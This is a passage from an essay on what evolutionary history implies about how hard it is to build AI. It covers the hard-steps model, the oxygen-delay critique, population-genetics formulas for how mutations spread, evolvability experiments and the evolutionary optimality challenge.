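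Clever animals have evolved in several separate lineages. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses went on to evolve large nervous systems, memory and tool use. The human and crow lines separated about 300 million years ago, yet a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line split from ours about 100 million years ago, may be comparable in intelligence to chimpanzees and other great apes. If evolving a brain that can learn and use tools from a worm's nervous system had required extraordinary luck, it would be very surprising to find such brains in so many lineages.

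A sceptic could reply that birds and mammals did not evolve intelligence separately, because their common ancestor, a lizardlike animal, may already have had the important circuits and passed them on to both crows and apes. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) describes biologists' long argument about this. The American neuroanatomist Harvey Karten concluded in 1969 that birds and mammals had inherited their circuits from a common ancestor, because the circuits looked alike in adults. Luis Puelles, an anatomist in Spain, later studied embryos and concluded the opposite, because the structures grew from different parts of the pallium, a brain region that all vertebrates have.

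Studies in *Science* in February 2025 combined the two approaches. One team, led by Fernando García-Moreno, tracked when and where neurons formed in the embryos of chickens, mice and geckos. The finished circuits of birds and mammals were very similar, but they developed at different times, in a different order and in different regions. *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues, 2025) catalogued the cell types of the chicken pallium. Comparing them with those of lizards and mice showed that similar circuits can consist of different kinds of neuron. *Birds have developed complex brains independently from mammals*, from the University of the Basque Country, reports that birds kept most of the inhibitory neurons (which quiet other cells) found in other vertebrates, while their excitatory neurons (which pass signals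 on) evolved in their own way.

The independence is incomplete, because a third study found that mice, chickens and humans share some stretches of DNA that influence how these brain regions develop. Shulman and Bostrom had anticipated this kind of problem, using eyes as an example. Many lineages evolved eyes separately, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins that their common ancestor already had. Likewise, some obscure feature of the ancestral worm might have been extremely unlikely to evolve and essential to every clever animal that came later. Nervous systems are an obvious candidate, since Shulman and Bostrom say they evolved only once.

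Crows and octopuses may also have a kind of intelligence that cannot develop much further. Shulman and Bostrom compare them to chess programs, which beat people at chess but use methods that are hard to adapt to anything else. No other lineage has reached the human level, but this is hard to interpret because humans may have driven their nearest rivals to extinction and now occupy the niche that another tool-using species would need. A first civilization would therefore tend to find itself alone even if intelligence were quite easy to evolve. Convergence gives good evidence about the steps from early nervous systems to clever animals, but very little about earlier or later steps.

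### Picking locks against the clock

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that the time humans took to appear is within a factor of about two of the total time the Earth stays habitable. He saw no reason why the typical time for evolving intelligence should match the lifetime of a star. If the typical time were much shorter, we should find ourselves on a younger planet. If it were much longer, intelligence would rarely evolve, but on the few planets where it did, it would have appeared before the planet became uninhabitable, often late in the habitable period. Carter concluded that the typical time is much longer and that intelligent life is rare.

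His explanation was that evolution had to pass through a few hard steps, changes whose expected waiting time exceeds the period in which a planet can support life. Shulman and Bostrom quote a 1998 illustration of the mathematics by the economist Robin Hanson, in which someone has to open five locks by guessing at random. The locks have from one to five dials, so they take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. Everyone who tries has one hour for all five, and we hear only about those who succeed. In a typical success, the times might be 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The two easy locks can be recognized by their short times, but the other three times are too similar to show which lock usually takes 100 hours.

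This happens because a lock that takes 100 hours on average is about equally likely to open in any given minute of the hour. A lock that takes a million years is far less likely to open in any of those minutes, but its chances are just as evenly spread. Conditioning on success therefore removes the difference between them. For *n* hard steps that must happen in order, with average waiting times *a*₁ to *aₙ*, the chance of completing them all by time *t* is approximately

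$$P(t) \approx \frac{t^n}{n!\, a_1 a_2 \cdots a_n}.$$

If the planet stays habitable for a time *T*, the share of successful planets that finish by time *t* is

$$\frac{P(t)}{P(T)} = \left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^n,$$

and the waiting times cancel out. Biologists know this mathematics from elsewhere. Hanson and colleagues note in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) that the same model dates from 1953, when it described how cancer appears after a series of unlikely mutations, and that data on the timing of cancers have confirmed the power law.

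For the Earth, *t* is about 4.5 billion years and *T* about 5.6 billion, since the brightening Sun will probably make the planet uninhabitable in roughly 1.1 billion years. The ratio *t*/*T* is therefore about 0.80. With three hard steps, (*t*/*T*)³, or about 52 percent, of successful planets would have produced intelligence as early as ours did. With seven steps the share is about 22 percent (Hanson's own calculation gave 21), with twenty it is about 1 percent, and with a hundred it is about one in three billion. These figures are sensitive to how long the Earth stays habitable. If it had 1.9 billion years left, the upper end of recent estimates, the share for seven steps would fall below 9 percent.

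Carter first proposed one or two steps because he assumed the Earth would stay habitable for as long as the Sun burned steadily, about ten billion years in total. He raised the number in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), based on the shorter estimate of how long the Earth will stay habitable.

The model limits the number of lucky steps but not how improbable each one was. Suppose there were four steps, each with an average wait of ten times the habitable period. One planet in 240,000 would complete them all. If each average wait were a thousand times the habitable period, one planet in 24 trillion would. The successful planets would have the same range of histories in both cases. A single step could even have odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. The timing does rule out a history in which brains needed hundreds of separate strokes of luck, one after another, which a sceptic might well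 have thought likely before looking at the dates.

Another kind of luck leaves no trace in the timing. It comes from what Hanson and colleagues call a "try-once" step, which either succeeds immediately or fails for good. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, nervous systems may evolve easily, but most designs can't be built up into a human-level brain, and whichever design comes first fills every niche and keeps the others out. Most planets would then get stuck early with a poor design. On the few that got a good one, evolution would continue without delay, and the inhabitants would see nothing unusual in the fossil record.

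### From apes to humans

Hard steps are spread over billions of years, so several are unlikely to occur close together. The last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees lived about six million years ago. Suppose there were five hard steps in the Earth's 4.5 billion years and the last of them produced humans. The chance that any of the other four also fell within the last six million years is about 4 × 6/4,500, or half a percent. Shulman and Bostrom therefore infer with high confidence that this period contained at most one hard step.

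Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, goes further and argues that the interval from the early hominid *Australopithecus* to modern humans is too short to contain even one hard step. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, does count the emergence of humans as a hard step. The disagreement depends on when that step first became possible. If only an ape could take it, it took six million years, with another 1.1 billion still available. A hard step that succeeded would be about equally likely to happen at any point in that time, so it would happen this early in only about one in 180 cases. But Watson sees no fundamental reason why a technologically able species couldn't have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years. If many kinds of animal could have taken the step, it took 500 million years out of a possible 1.6 billion,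 which would not be surprising for a hard step.

Either way, the model gives little support to the idea that apes had to be lucky repeatedly to become human. The remaining possibility is that they needed one rare combination of traits, perhaps a capable brain together with hands, a social life and language. The first hard steps Carter suggested were the genetic code and "the final breakthrough in cerebral development", and *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) returns to a similar pair, the genetic code and symbolic language.

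The simple model behind this inference treats each step as permanent, but an asteroid could wipe out every species that carried an innovation. If that happens often, most successful planets will be ones where the later steps followed quickly, before the next disaster. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, by Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, extends Carter's model to include such setbacks. Shulman and Bostrom accept that the simple model would then underestimate the number of hard steps, but they think the effect is much weaker at plausible rates of catastrophe, because planets that take longer also get more chances to succeed.

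### Waiting for oxygen

A more basic challenge came from Earth scientists. Carter had found it hard to think of anything that would have delayed us if intelligence typically evolves quickly, so he rejected that possibility. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, reply that geologists can easily identify causes of delay. People need an atmosphere with at least 53 to 59 percent of today's oxygen, judging by the highest permanent settlements. The air reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago, so the Earth was uninhabitable for humans for the first 91 percent of its history. Complex cells and animals need less oxygen, but they too probably could not have arisen until roughly halfway through that history. On this view, humans evolved late because the Earth took so long to become suitable for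 them, and there may have been no hard steps.

Mills and colleagues also question the usual evidence that particular steps were hard, which is that they happened only once. They examine the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals, and humans. An event can look unique because the other examples died out. The ancestors of plants and algae captured a photosynthetic bacterium more than a billion years ago, and biologists long thought this had happened only once, until they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had independently done much the same thing about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, nobody could now tell that there had been a second case.

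An event can also be unique because the first success prevents others. The first organisms to release oxygen may have outcompeted any later ones before those could produce it too, and the oxygen destroyed the conditions in which life had begun. Humans may have done something similar to other hominids. Mills and colleagues claim to have found a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not to have refuted it.

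Hanson replied in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, which he updated when the final version of the paper appeared. He grants that the environment might have delayed any one of the steps, but he thinks Mills and colleagues leave too much unexplained. The major steps are spaced fairly evenly, and the gaps between them are similar to the time the Earth has left. We would expect both if the hard-steps model were right, but without it the second looks to him like a remarkable coincidence. We also see no other civilizations in space. If planets like the Earth regularly produce people, something must nearly always stop those people from spreading through space, and Mills and colleagues don't suggest what.

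The even spacing is weaker evidence than Hanson suggests. Mills and colleagues find that the gaps between their five candidates differ by no more than a factor of two or three. The model doesn't predict such regularity, because it places the steps at random, and four random gaps would be that similar only about a tenth of the time. Some researchers have also used even spacing to decide which events count as hard steps, so the regularity in their lists is partly a result of how they chose the events. On the empty sky, Mills and colleagues point out that astronomers have searched very little of it. This is a good explanation for why we haven't detected faint radio signals, but it doesn't explain as well why we haven't seen civilizations that rebuild whole galaxies, which are what Hanson has in mind.

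Watson, who cites Mills and colleagues, tries to combine the two accounts. He adds periods in which the next step can't happen because the planet is still changing. If these delays total *Δ*, the last of *n* hard steps comes on average at

$$\frac{nT + \Delta}{n+1}.$$

Earth's history best fits four hard steps if there were no delays, and two or three if there were 1.5 billion years of delay. Those two or three would be humans and one or two earlier steps, probably oxygen-releasing photosynthesis and complex cells. Watson and his opponents agree that telescopes could test whether hard steps exist by looking for chemical signs of photosynthesis in the atmospheres of other planets. Almost no planets should show these signs if hard steps exist, but the signs should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough if they don't.

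### Hard for evolution, but not for engineers

This dispute matters less to AI builders than to astronomers. Mills and colleagues argue that evolution needed time and a suitable planet but not extraordinary luck. Even if Carter, Hanson and Watson are right that it did need luck, most of that luck was needed for steps that engineers don't have to repeat, such as photosynthesis. Of the five popular candidates for these unlikely steps, only the last is specifically about intelligence.

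Even a step that does concern intelligence may be hard for evolution but easy for people. Yudkowsky's example is the freely rotating wheel. Wheels are very efficient, but evolution has almost never produced one, though it did so at the scale of molecules, in an enzyme that helps cells store energy. Wheels are rare in nature because half a wheel is no use to an animal, whereas an engineer can imagine the whole wheel before making any of it. Yudkowsky argues that even if some step on the way to mice was so improbable that it made mice 10⁵⁰ times rarer in the universe, a human engineer might still take it without difficulty.

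He also makes a stronger claim, that if natural selection eventually solves a problem, even after 10¹⁰⁰ tries, the problem can't be very hard in an absolute sense, because selection is so stupid. That doesn't follow, because intelligence helps only when a problem has some structure to exploit. A safe with a random hundred-digit combination will also open after about 10¹⁰⁰ tries, and a clever person guessing at the combination will do no better than a stupid one. Designing a wheel is a problem with plenty of structure, but we can't infer from the existence of brains that designing intelligence is too.

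His fallback argument is more convincing. If mice turned out to be mysteriously hard to design, engineers could take real mice apart and see how they work. Even if evolution needed luck, engineers can study what it produced. AI developers have mostly copied from human writing rather than from brains, but the principle is the same.

Yudkowsky suggested that a hidden hard step might show up as many different AI systems improving for a while and then all getting stuck at around the same point, below the general intelligence of a mouse. No such barrier has stopped the language models that now help solve open problems in mathematics. But they are an imperfect test, because learning from human text could bypass a step that would have stopped a system learning from scratch.

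The objection therefore still defeats the direct argument that humans must have been easy to evolve because they exist, unless one accepts SIA. It is much weaker against the claim that engineers can build intelligence. A sceptic who uses it against that claim has to say which step needed luck, and there are few plausible candidates in the history of brains: the first nervous system, an early design that happened to scale, or the final combination that made one clever species capable of science. The sceptic also has to explain why engineers would need the same luck when they have working examples to learn from.

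## How natural selection searches: slowly and without a goal

Even if evolution needed no unusual luck, it took more than half a billion years to get from the first nervous systems to people, and nothing steered it toward them. Sceptics about AI argue that such a slow process is an odd reason to expect quick progress. Optimists answer that if such an inefficient method succeeded, a better one should succeed more easily. Population genetics, the mathematics of how genes spread, can be used to work out how inefficient natural selection is.

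### How a useful mutation spreads

Suppose a mutation appears in one animal and gives its bearers 3 percent more offspring than other members of the species, an advantage biologists write as *s* = 0.03. This is a large advantage for a single mutation, but the mutation will still probably disappear. In a stable population, each copy of an ordinary gene leaves an average of one copy in the next generation. Each copy of this mutation leaves an average of 1.03, but the actual number varies by chance and is often zero. If the number follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent random events, the chance of zero is about 36 percent. *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context* gives the chance of loss in the first generation as about 37 percent for very small advantages. By the second generation, the mutation is slightly more likely than not to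 be gone.

Let *p* be the chance that the mutation founds a line that lasts. The line dies out only if none of the copies in the next generation founds a lasting line of its own. On average (1 + *s*)*p* of them will, so the Poisson chance that none does gives

$$1 - p = e^{-(1+s)p}.$$

When *s* and *p* are small, the right-hand side is close to 1 − (1 + *s*)*p* + *p*²/2, and the equation reduces to

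$$p \approx 2s.$$

For our mutation, that is 6 percent. Once there are a hundred copies, the chance that all their lines die out is only about a quarter of a percent, so a mutation that gets that far almost always reaches fixation, meaning every member of the population carries it.

The rule dates from the 1920s and is known as Haldane's formula, after the British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane. *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* reports a computer test in a population of 250,000, with 200,000 runs for each value of *s*. The results followed 2*s* closely for small advantages and fell below it for larger ones. For a 50 percent advantage, 2*s* would make the mutation certain to spread, while the full equation gives it a 58 percent chance. The formula also assumes that the number of offspring doesn't vary too much by luck from parent to parent.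 According to *Haldane’s formula in Cannings models*, the chance is 2*s* divided by the variance in the number of offspring, which is about 1 in the standard model. In a species where a few lucky parents produce most of the young and the variance is 4, our mutation's chance drops to 1.5 percent.

A successful mutation then takes a long time to spread. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of 1 + *s* in each generation. It starts at about 1 to *N*, where *N* is the size of the population, and ends at about *N* to 1, when a single non-carrier is left. It has to grow by a factor of *N*² in all, which takes

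$$\frac{\ln N^2}{\ln(1+s)} \approx \frac{2 \ln N}{s}$$

generations. With *N* = 500,000 and *s* = 0.03, that is about 875 generations, or some 22,000 years for a species with 25 years between generations. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, used these two formulas to argue that biologists can calculate exactly how stupid evolution is. In his later paper on the intelligence explosion, Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine that every 2 percent improvement to car engines since the Model T had needed a thousand generations to catch on, and had only a 4 percent chance of catching on at all.

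The mutation also has to occur before it can spread. In a population of a million, with one copying error per hundred million letters of DNA, a particular mutation occurs about once in a hundred generations. If each occurrence has a 6 percent chance of succeeding, it takes about 17 occurrences, or 1,700 generations, before one succeeds. That is longer than the 920 generations it then needs to spread. A population a thousand times larger would cut the wait to less than two generations, but the mutation would then take about 50 percent longer to spread.

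Although selection is slow, it greatly raises the odds that a useful mutation will spread to the whole population. A mutation with no effect on its bearers can also spread that far by chance. In a population of 500,000 animals, the odds of this are one in a million, because each of the million copies of the gene (two per animal) is equally likely to become the ancestor of all later copies. A mutation that gives a 3 percent advantage is 60,000 times as likely to spread to every animal.

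### Selection uses up variation

In 1930 the British statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which relates the speed of improvement to the amount of variation. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, gives a short derivation for a population without mutation. Let *xᵢ* be the share of the population that belongs to type *i*, *fᵢ* the fitness of that type, and *f̄* the mean fitness. After one generation of selection the type's share is *xᵢfᵢ*/*f̄*, because types with above-average fitness grow at the expense of the rest. The new mean is the sum of *xᵢfᵢ*²/*f̄*, so the gain is

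$$\frac{\sum_i x_i f_i^2}{\bar f} - \bar f = \frac{\sum_i x_i f_i^2 - \bar f^2}{\bar f} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{\bar f}.$$

Suppose half of a population leave one offspring each and the other half leave three. Mean fitness is 2 and the variance is 1, so the theorem predicts a gain of one half. Three quarters of the next generation belong to the more fertile type, so their mean fitness is ¼ × 1 + ¾ × 3 = 2.5, as predicted. The following generations average 2.8 and then 2.93. The mean can't fall because a variance can't be negative, but it never passes 3, the fitness of the best type present at the start.

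The theorem also explains why most of the 875 generations pass while the mutation is either very rare or almost universal. When one animal in 500,000 carries the mutation, the variance in fitness is about 125,000 times smaller than when half of them do, so selection raises average fitness far more slowly. Getting from 1 percent of the population to 99 percent takes only about 300 generations.

Without new mutations, improvement stops when the variation runs out. With them, fitness no longer has to rise, because most mutations are harmful and pull the average down. Harris shows that selection may not even favour the fittest type. He pictures fitness as the height of a landscape in which each point is a possible set of genes. For a smooth, bell-shaped peak in two dimensions, a population living there grows in the long run at the rate

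$$\lambda = f_{\max} \times \frac{2}{2+\nu+\sqrt{\nu^2+4\nu}},$$

where *f*ₘₐₓ is the height of the peak and *ν* is the square of the typical size of a mutation divided by the width of the peak. Take a peak of height 2 that is only as wide as a typical mutation (*ν* = 1), and another of height 1 that is ten times as wide (*ν* = 0.01). The first population grows at a rate of 0.76 and the second at 0.90, so the second takes over, although its best members are only half as fit. Too many offspring of the first population fall off the sides. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", and experiments with viruses have confirmed it.

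### One part at a time

Selection can spread many mutations at once if each is useful by itself. It is much slower when one is useful only in combination with another. Suppose that mutation B gives a 5 percent advantage to animals that also carry mutation A, and does nothing for the rest. While 1 percent of the population carries A, a new copy of B has an average advantage of 0.05 percent, and therefore a 0.1 percent chance of spreading to the whole population. When every animal has A, the chance is 10 percent. An animal with both mutations can't reliably pass them on together, because sexual reproduction shuffles genes and usually separates them. B is therefore unlikely to spread until A is common, a third mutation that needs both is unlikely to spread until B is common, and so on.

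In the essay, Yudkowsky describes this as a strict queue, in which each mutation takes about a thousand generations. In the discussion underneath, he conceded that B would come under real selection pressure once half the population had A, but he didn't know how to calculate when that would be. By the argument above, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers has to grow by a factor of *N* to reach one to one, and by *N* again to reach fixation, so A reaches half the population in half the time it takes to reach fixation. Ten mutations that each give a 3 percent advantage would need 8,750 generations in a strict queue. If each could start when the one before it reached half the population, they would need about 4,800. If none depended on any other, they would need only 875.

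The more parts a mechanism has, the more it matters that the gene for each part is nearly universal. If an eye needs a hundred genes and each is independently present in 99 percent of animals, only 37 percent of them have the full set. A programmer can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, because she can write a part that is useless until she adds another one tomorrow. She can also post the result online for others to copy, whereas foxes can't copy a better venom that evolves in a species of snake.

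Yudkowsky counts three cases in which a freely rotating wheel evolved, all microscopic: the enzyme ATP synthase, the whip-like propeller of bacteria, and a third whose name he had forgotten. The third may have been the propeller of archaea, another group of single-celled organisms, which looks similar to the bacterial one but has a separate origin. Half a wheel is useless, but the bacterial propeller seems to have evolved from parts that already had other functions. Its rotary motor may have started out as a device for injecting toxins into other cells.

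But animals may lack wheels for other reasons. Blood vessels couldn't cross the gap between a living wheel and its axle, so the wheel would be hard to grow and feed even if selection could plan ahead. Wheels are also much less useful without roads. Rolling resistance is five to eight times higher on soil than on concrete, and ten to fifteen times higher on sand, and a wheel may be unable to climb anything taller than about 40 percent of its own height. When the Roman roads of the Middle East and North Africa fell into disrepair, people there gave up carts for camels. About half of all known bacteria have a propeller, so selection can produce rotation where it is useful and the parts are available. The arithmetic of A and B is therefore better evidence than the lack of wheels that selection handles dependent parts badly.

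### Selecting for something else

These formulas describe how selection spreads whatever increases the number of offspring, which intelligence often doesn't do. Besides the extra energy and slower growth it requires, Shulman and Bostrom mention danger, since an animal that will probably be eaten within a year has little time to benefit from being able to learn. All of this reduces *s*. If a cleverer brain brings a 5 percent advantage in finding food but loses 4.7 percent to extra food needs and delay, the net advantage is 0.3 percent. The mutation's chance of fixation is then 0.6 percent instead of 10, and spreading through half a million animals takes 8,750 generations instead of 525. This also delays any later improvement that builds on it.

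Much of the selection in our past had nothing to do with brains. Parasites evolve ways around their hosts' immune systems, the hosts evolve new defences, and neither side gains for long. Biologists call this a Red Queen's race, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place. Populations also get stuck at local optima, designs that any small change makes worse even though a much better design exists. A programmer who noticed this could make the search explore more widely for a while, or set a series of intelligence tests that get harder in small steps. Natural selection also has no record of which mutations have failed, so the same lethal ones keep arising and killing their bearers. Some mutations have similar effects, so a programmer could test a few and predict the rest, but natural selection makes no use of these similarities.

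Shulman and Bostrom call these inefficiencies only in relation to producing intelligence, since an antelope still benefits from a good immune system.

### What the slowness shows

Sceptics are right that the history of life contains no example of intelligence appearing quickly, but this doesn't show that engineers will need a long time, because years are a poor measure of how hard a search is. Our mutation takes 22,000 years to spread because the animals in the example take 25 years to replace themselves. A computer that completed a generation every minute would finish in under 15 hours, although the computation needed to replay evolution shows how hard it would be to run realistic generations nearly that fast. Some of the time before intelligence appeared may also not have gone into searching, if animals had to wait for oxygen to build up in the air.

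Defenders of the evolutionary argument go further and treat evolution's record as an upper limit, as Cotra did with its computation. Yudkowsky imagines a curve that shows how difficult it is to reach each level of intelligence. He argues that the curve for engineers should lie below the curve for natural selection everywhere, because blind mutation will get stuck in places where foresight and abstract reasoning carry on, and the reverse should be rare. If *E*(*x*) is the amount of search that evolution needed to reach level *x*, and *H*(*x*) is the amount that human engineers need, then

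$$H(x) \le E(x).$$

One objection to this limit is that evolution sometimes does better than engineers. A reader of the 2007 essay quoted the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who point out that random changes aren't limited by what any designer can understand. Evolution can therefore arrive at subtle solutions that nobody would have thought of. The limit still holds in principle, because engineers who run out of ideas can try random changes too. In practice, that would require as much searching as evolution did, which engineers can't do.

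Even if the limit holds, we can't infer from it how much faster engineers will be. If someone without a map crosses a mountain range in a year, someone with a map should need no more than a year, but might need a week or eleven months. To calculate the ratio of speeds, we would need to know *H*, and the inequality allows any value from almost nothing up to *E*. It is consistent with both the smallest and largest savings that Shulman and Bostrom considered, although the largest is 10²⁰ times the smallest.

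The inequality also does not determine the shape of the engineers' curve. Yudkowsky considers a world in which engineers take eighty years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus*, an extinct human species, and another ninety to get from there to *Homo sapiens*. Evolution covered the second stretch in about 1.8 million years, or 0.3 percent of the time since nervous systems appeared, if they appeared 600 million years ago. The engineers would spend more than half their total time on that stretch, yet still reach both levels far faster than evolution did. Yudkowsky admits that this is possible, and that we may be unable to conclude much about how long AI will take to develop, but says it would astonish him. Humans and chimpanzees share most of their brain structure, so he finds it hard to believe that engineers could build nearly all of a human brain and then struggle with the last small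 part.

His astonishment is reasonable if engineers build something like a brain, but less so if they don't. He says himself that if the eighty-and-ninety-year scenario turned out to be real, he would guess that engineers had matched *Homo erectus* by some quite different method that didn't generalize. Either way, his argument is about how brains are put together, and the limit taken from evolution adds very little to it.

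### What the lack of a goal shows

Optimists often add that evolution was not directed at producing intelligence, so people who are trying to produce it should succeed sooner. Sceptics can use the same fact. In the discussion of his essay, Yudkowsky reminded readers who were enthusiastic about evolutionary algorithms that evolution took billions of years to reach the Cambrian explosion, when most of the major groups of animals appeared. One of them replied that this would be a powerful argument if evolution had been directed at producing complex animals, but it wasn't, and single-celled organisms were doing perfectly well.

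That reply is a good one, and it applies to intelligence too. If being able to do algebra would not have helped any animal before the apes leave more offspring, its absence for half a billion years is no evidence of how hard that ability is to evolve.

But the reply weakens the optimists' evidence as well. To judge how hard a task is from how often it succeeds, we need to know the number of attempts. Evolution has produced human-level intelligence once. If every animal species that ever lived counts as an attempt, there were many millions of failures and the task looks extremely hard. But if we count only lineages in which each increase in intelligence would have been a net advantage, there may have been just a handful of attempts, and the task looks fairly easy. Evolution wasn't attempting anything, so there is no correct number. We could try to estimate how strongly selection favoured intelligence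 in each lineage, but nobody has done that for the whole history of animals.

The claim that evolution found intelligence without trying is also misleading if selection in the human line strongly favoured cleverness. In that case, the last stretch was closer to a directed search, although no one was directing it. These problems affect the upper limit on how hard intelligence is to produce less than they affect the success rate. If a search that mostly selected for other things eventually produced a mind, a search of the same size devoted to minds should normally do at least as well. The lack of a goal is therefore a reason to think that the true difficulty is below the limit, but we can't tell how far below.

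An engineer with a goal may also throw away things that a process without a goal would keep. If the bacterial propeller began as a device for injecting toxins, anyone breeding those early bacteria for swimming speed would have had no reason to keep the device.

### What evolution had that engineers lack

The huge number of organisms made up for some of evolution's slowness. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by the computer scientist Eric Baum that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have lived on Earth. Each tested a slightly different set of genes, in parallel with others. Parallel testing largely removes the problem of slow spread for improvements that don't depend on one another, since thousands can spread toward fixation at the same time. It helps much less when each improvement depends on an earlier one.

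Even so, evolution can't have tried every possible genome. DNA has four letters, so there are more than 10⁴⁰ possible sequences just 67 letters long, and the human genome has about three billion letters. Baum used his estimate to make this point. Selection must instead have worked through a series of partly useful designs.

Evolution also had realistic tests that nobody had to build, because each animal's test was its whole life in the physical world. An engineer has to build a test, and the programs that pass it may lack the ability she wanted.

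### Whether evolution learns

Some biologists think evolution is a cleverer search than the formulas suggest. Watson and Szathmáry (2016) argue in *How Can Evolution Learn?* that learning theory and evolutionary theory describe the same kind of process, in which many small adjustments build up knowledge from past experience and improve later responses. If they are right, the process of evolution can itself improve over time. (This is Richard Watson, a computer scientist, not the Watson of the hard-steps debate.)

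Watson (2017), in *Intelligent design without a creator?*, illustrates the idea with leg length. If mutations change the length of the front and back legs separately, a species needs several mutations to become taller, and an animal with only one pair lengthened may be worse off. If the lengths are linked, a single mutation makes the whole animal taller. Genes control such links by switching one another on and off, and mutations can alter how strongly one gene affects another. *Evolutionary Connectionism* describes the simplest case, in which selection repeatedly favours two traits together and so also favours genes that make them vary together. Watson compares this process, which requires no foresight, to the training of a neural network, which strengthens the connections that lead to good results.

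Kouvaris, Clune, Watson and colleagues (2017) tested the comparison in a simulation in *How evolution learns to generalise*. Each virtual creature had a network of genes that determined whether it developed parts such as wings, antennae and a tail. Eight combinations of these parts formed a family. The researchers evolved the population toward three of them, periodically switching from one to another, and then looked at what the networks produced from random starting conditions. Networks that had only memorized their past would produce the three old forms, while networks that had learned what those forms had in common would also produce members of the family that selection had never favoured.

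Both happened, depending on the conditions. On its own, selection tended to make development rigid, because an animal that reliably grows a body suited to current conditions has more offspring now. Machine-learning researchers call this failure over-fitting, and their usual remedies worked here too. Adding noise to the environment, or penalizing connections between genes, led the networks to produce new members of the family. Switching between targets too quickly or too slowly spoiled the result.

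Evidence from living organisms has accumulated more slowly. Akst's *Evolvability, observed* reported that the most successful strains in a long-running *E. coli* experiment were those with the greatest potential to adapt further. But Wagner (2022) still found little experimental evidence that selection had favoured the ability to evolve for its own sake.

The best evidence so far that natural selection can improve the ability to evolve is Barnett, Meister and Rainey's *Experimental evolution of evolvability* (*Science*, February 2025). The researchers made lineages of bacteria repeatedly switch, by mutation, between a form that produces cellulose and one that doesn't. When a lineage failed to switch in time, they replaced it with a copy of a successful one. After three years and more than 500 mutations, one lineage had developed a stretch of DNA in which the same seven letters repeated several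 times. Cells easily add or drop a repeat when copying such DNA, and each error could turn a key gene on or off. The gene now mutated in this way about 10,000 times as often as in the ancestor. Mutations of this kind were associated with a fall in the share of lineages dying out at each switch, from 26 percent to 10 percent.

The Max Planck Society's *Adaptation with foresight* (2025) presents the result as a challenge to the view that evolution has no foresight. Barnett and colleagues are more careful, writing that the gene only "appears to anticipate environmental change". The gene prepares the bacteria for two conditions that their ancestors had already met dozens of times. The experiment also needed whole lineages to compete and replace one another, which many biologists think is rare in nature. Of the other three populations, one died out and two evolved a cruder solution. They lost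 the ability to repair their DNA, which raised their mutation rate across the genome by a factor of 300 or more.

*Evolution by natural induction* (2025) goes further, proposing that networks of genes, chemical reactions or species can adapt without any natural selection, and that selection sometimes only preserves adaptations this other process has produced. The paper shows that such a process is viable but does not establish how much of life's history it explains.

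Learning of this kind would change which mutations turn up, but not how they spread. A mutation that lengthens all four legs at once still has to escape early loss and then needs hundreds of generations to reach the whole population. But such learning would somewhat weaken the optimists' argument, which relies on evolution being a very poor searcher. If evolution searched better than they assume, its success is weaker evidence that intelligence is easy to find.

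## Whether intelligence can go beyond the human level

A sceptic can also use natural selection to argue that engineers won't get far past human intelligence. Selection is slow, but it spreads useful traits and has acted on brains for more than half a billion years. If greater intelligence were useful and easy to produce, people should already have it, so the sceptic concludes that it is either not useful or very hard to produce.

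In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) discuss this argument in connection with drugs and genetic changes meant to improve healthy people. They call it the evolutionary optimality challenge. Anyone who proposes such an improvement should be able to answer "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" They take the question seriously because doctors often do harm when they interfere with a body that nobody fully understands. But they think it sometimes has a good answer. Conditions may have changed since we evolved, what evolution selects for may differ from what we want, or evolution may have been unable to produce the improvement.

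### Why selection might have stopped short

Hunter-gatherers seem to have needed to count only to five or ten, so there was little selection for mathematical talent. People now earn their living with statistics and programming. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, suggest that fairly small changes to the brain might greatly improve formal mathematics, perhaps by weakening smell or the detection of movement. Prolonged concentration is also more useful now than it was then. Someone absorbed in one thing for hours might have missed a predator on the savannah, but would do well in an office.

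A change can also be good for people and bad for their reproduction. Selection would remove a change that made people better mathematicians but led them to have fewer children, though someone who loves mathematics might still want it. Bostrom and Sandberg accept this answer only if the person proposing the change can say how it would reduce the number of offspring. If nobody can think of a way, the change probably has some unnoticed effect, which could be a serious illness.

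In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) doubts that general intelligence is much use even for survival. Horseshoe crabs have lasted for more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. If Klotz is right, high intelligence may be rare because it is seldom an advantage. The comparison is uneven, though, since horseshoe crabs are a group of species and *Homo sapiens* is only one. We also can't infer from how long a lineage lasts whether its more intelligent members had more offspring, which determines whether intelligence spreads.

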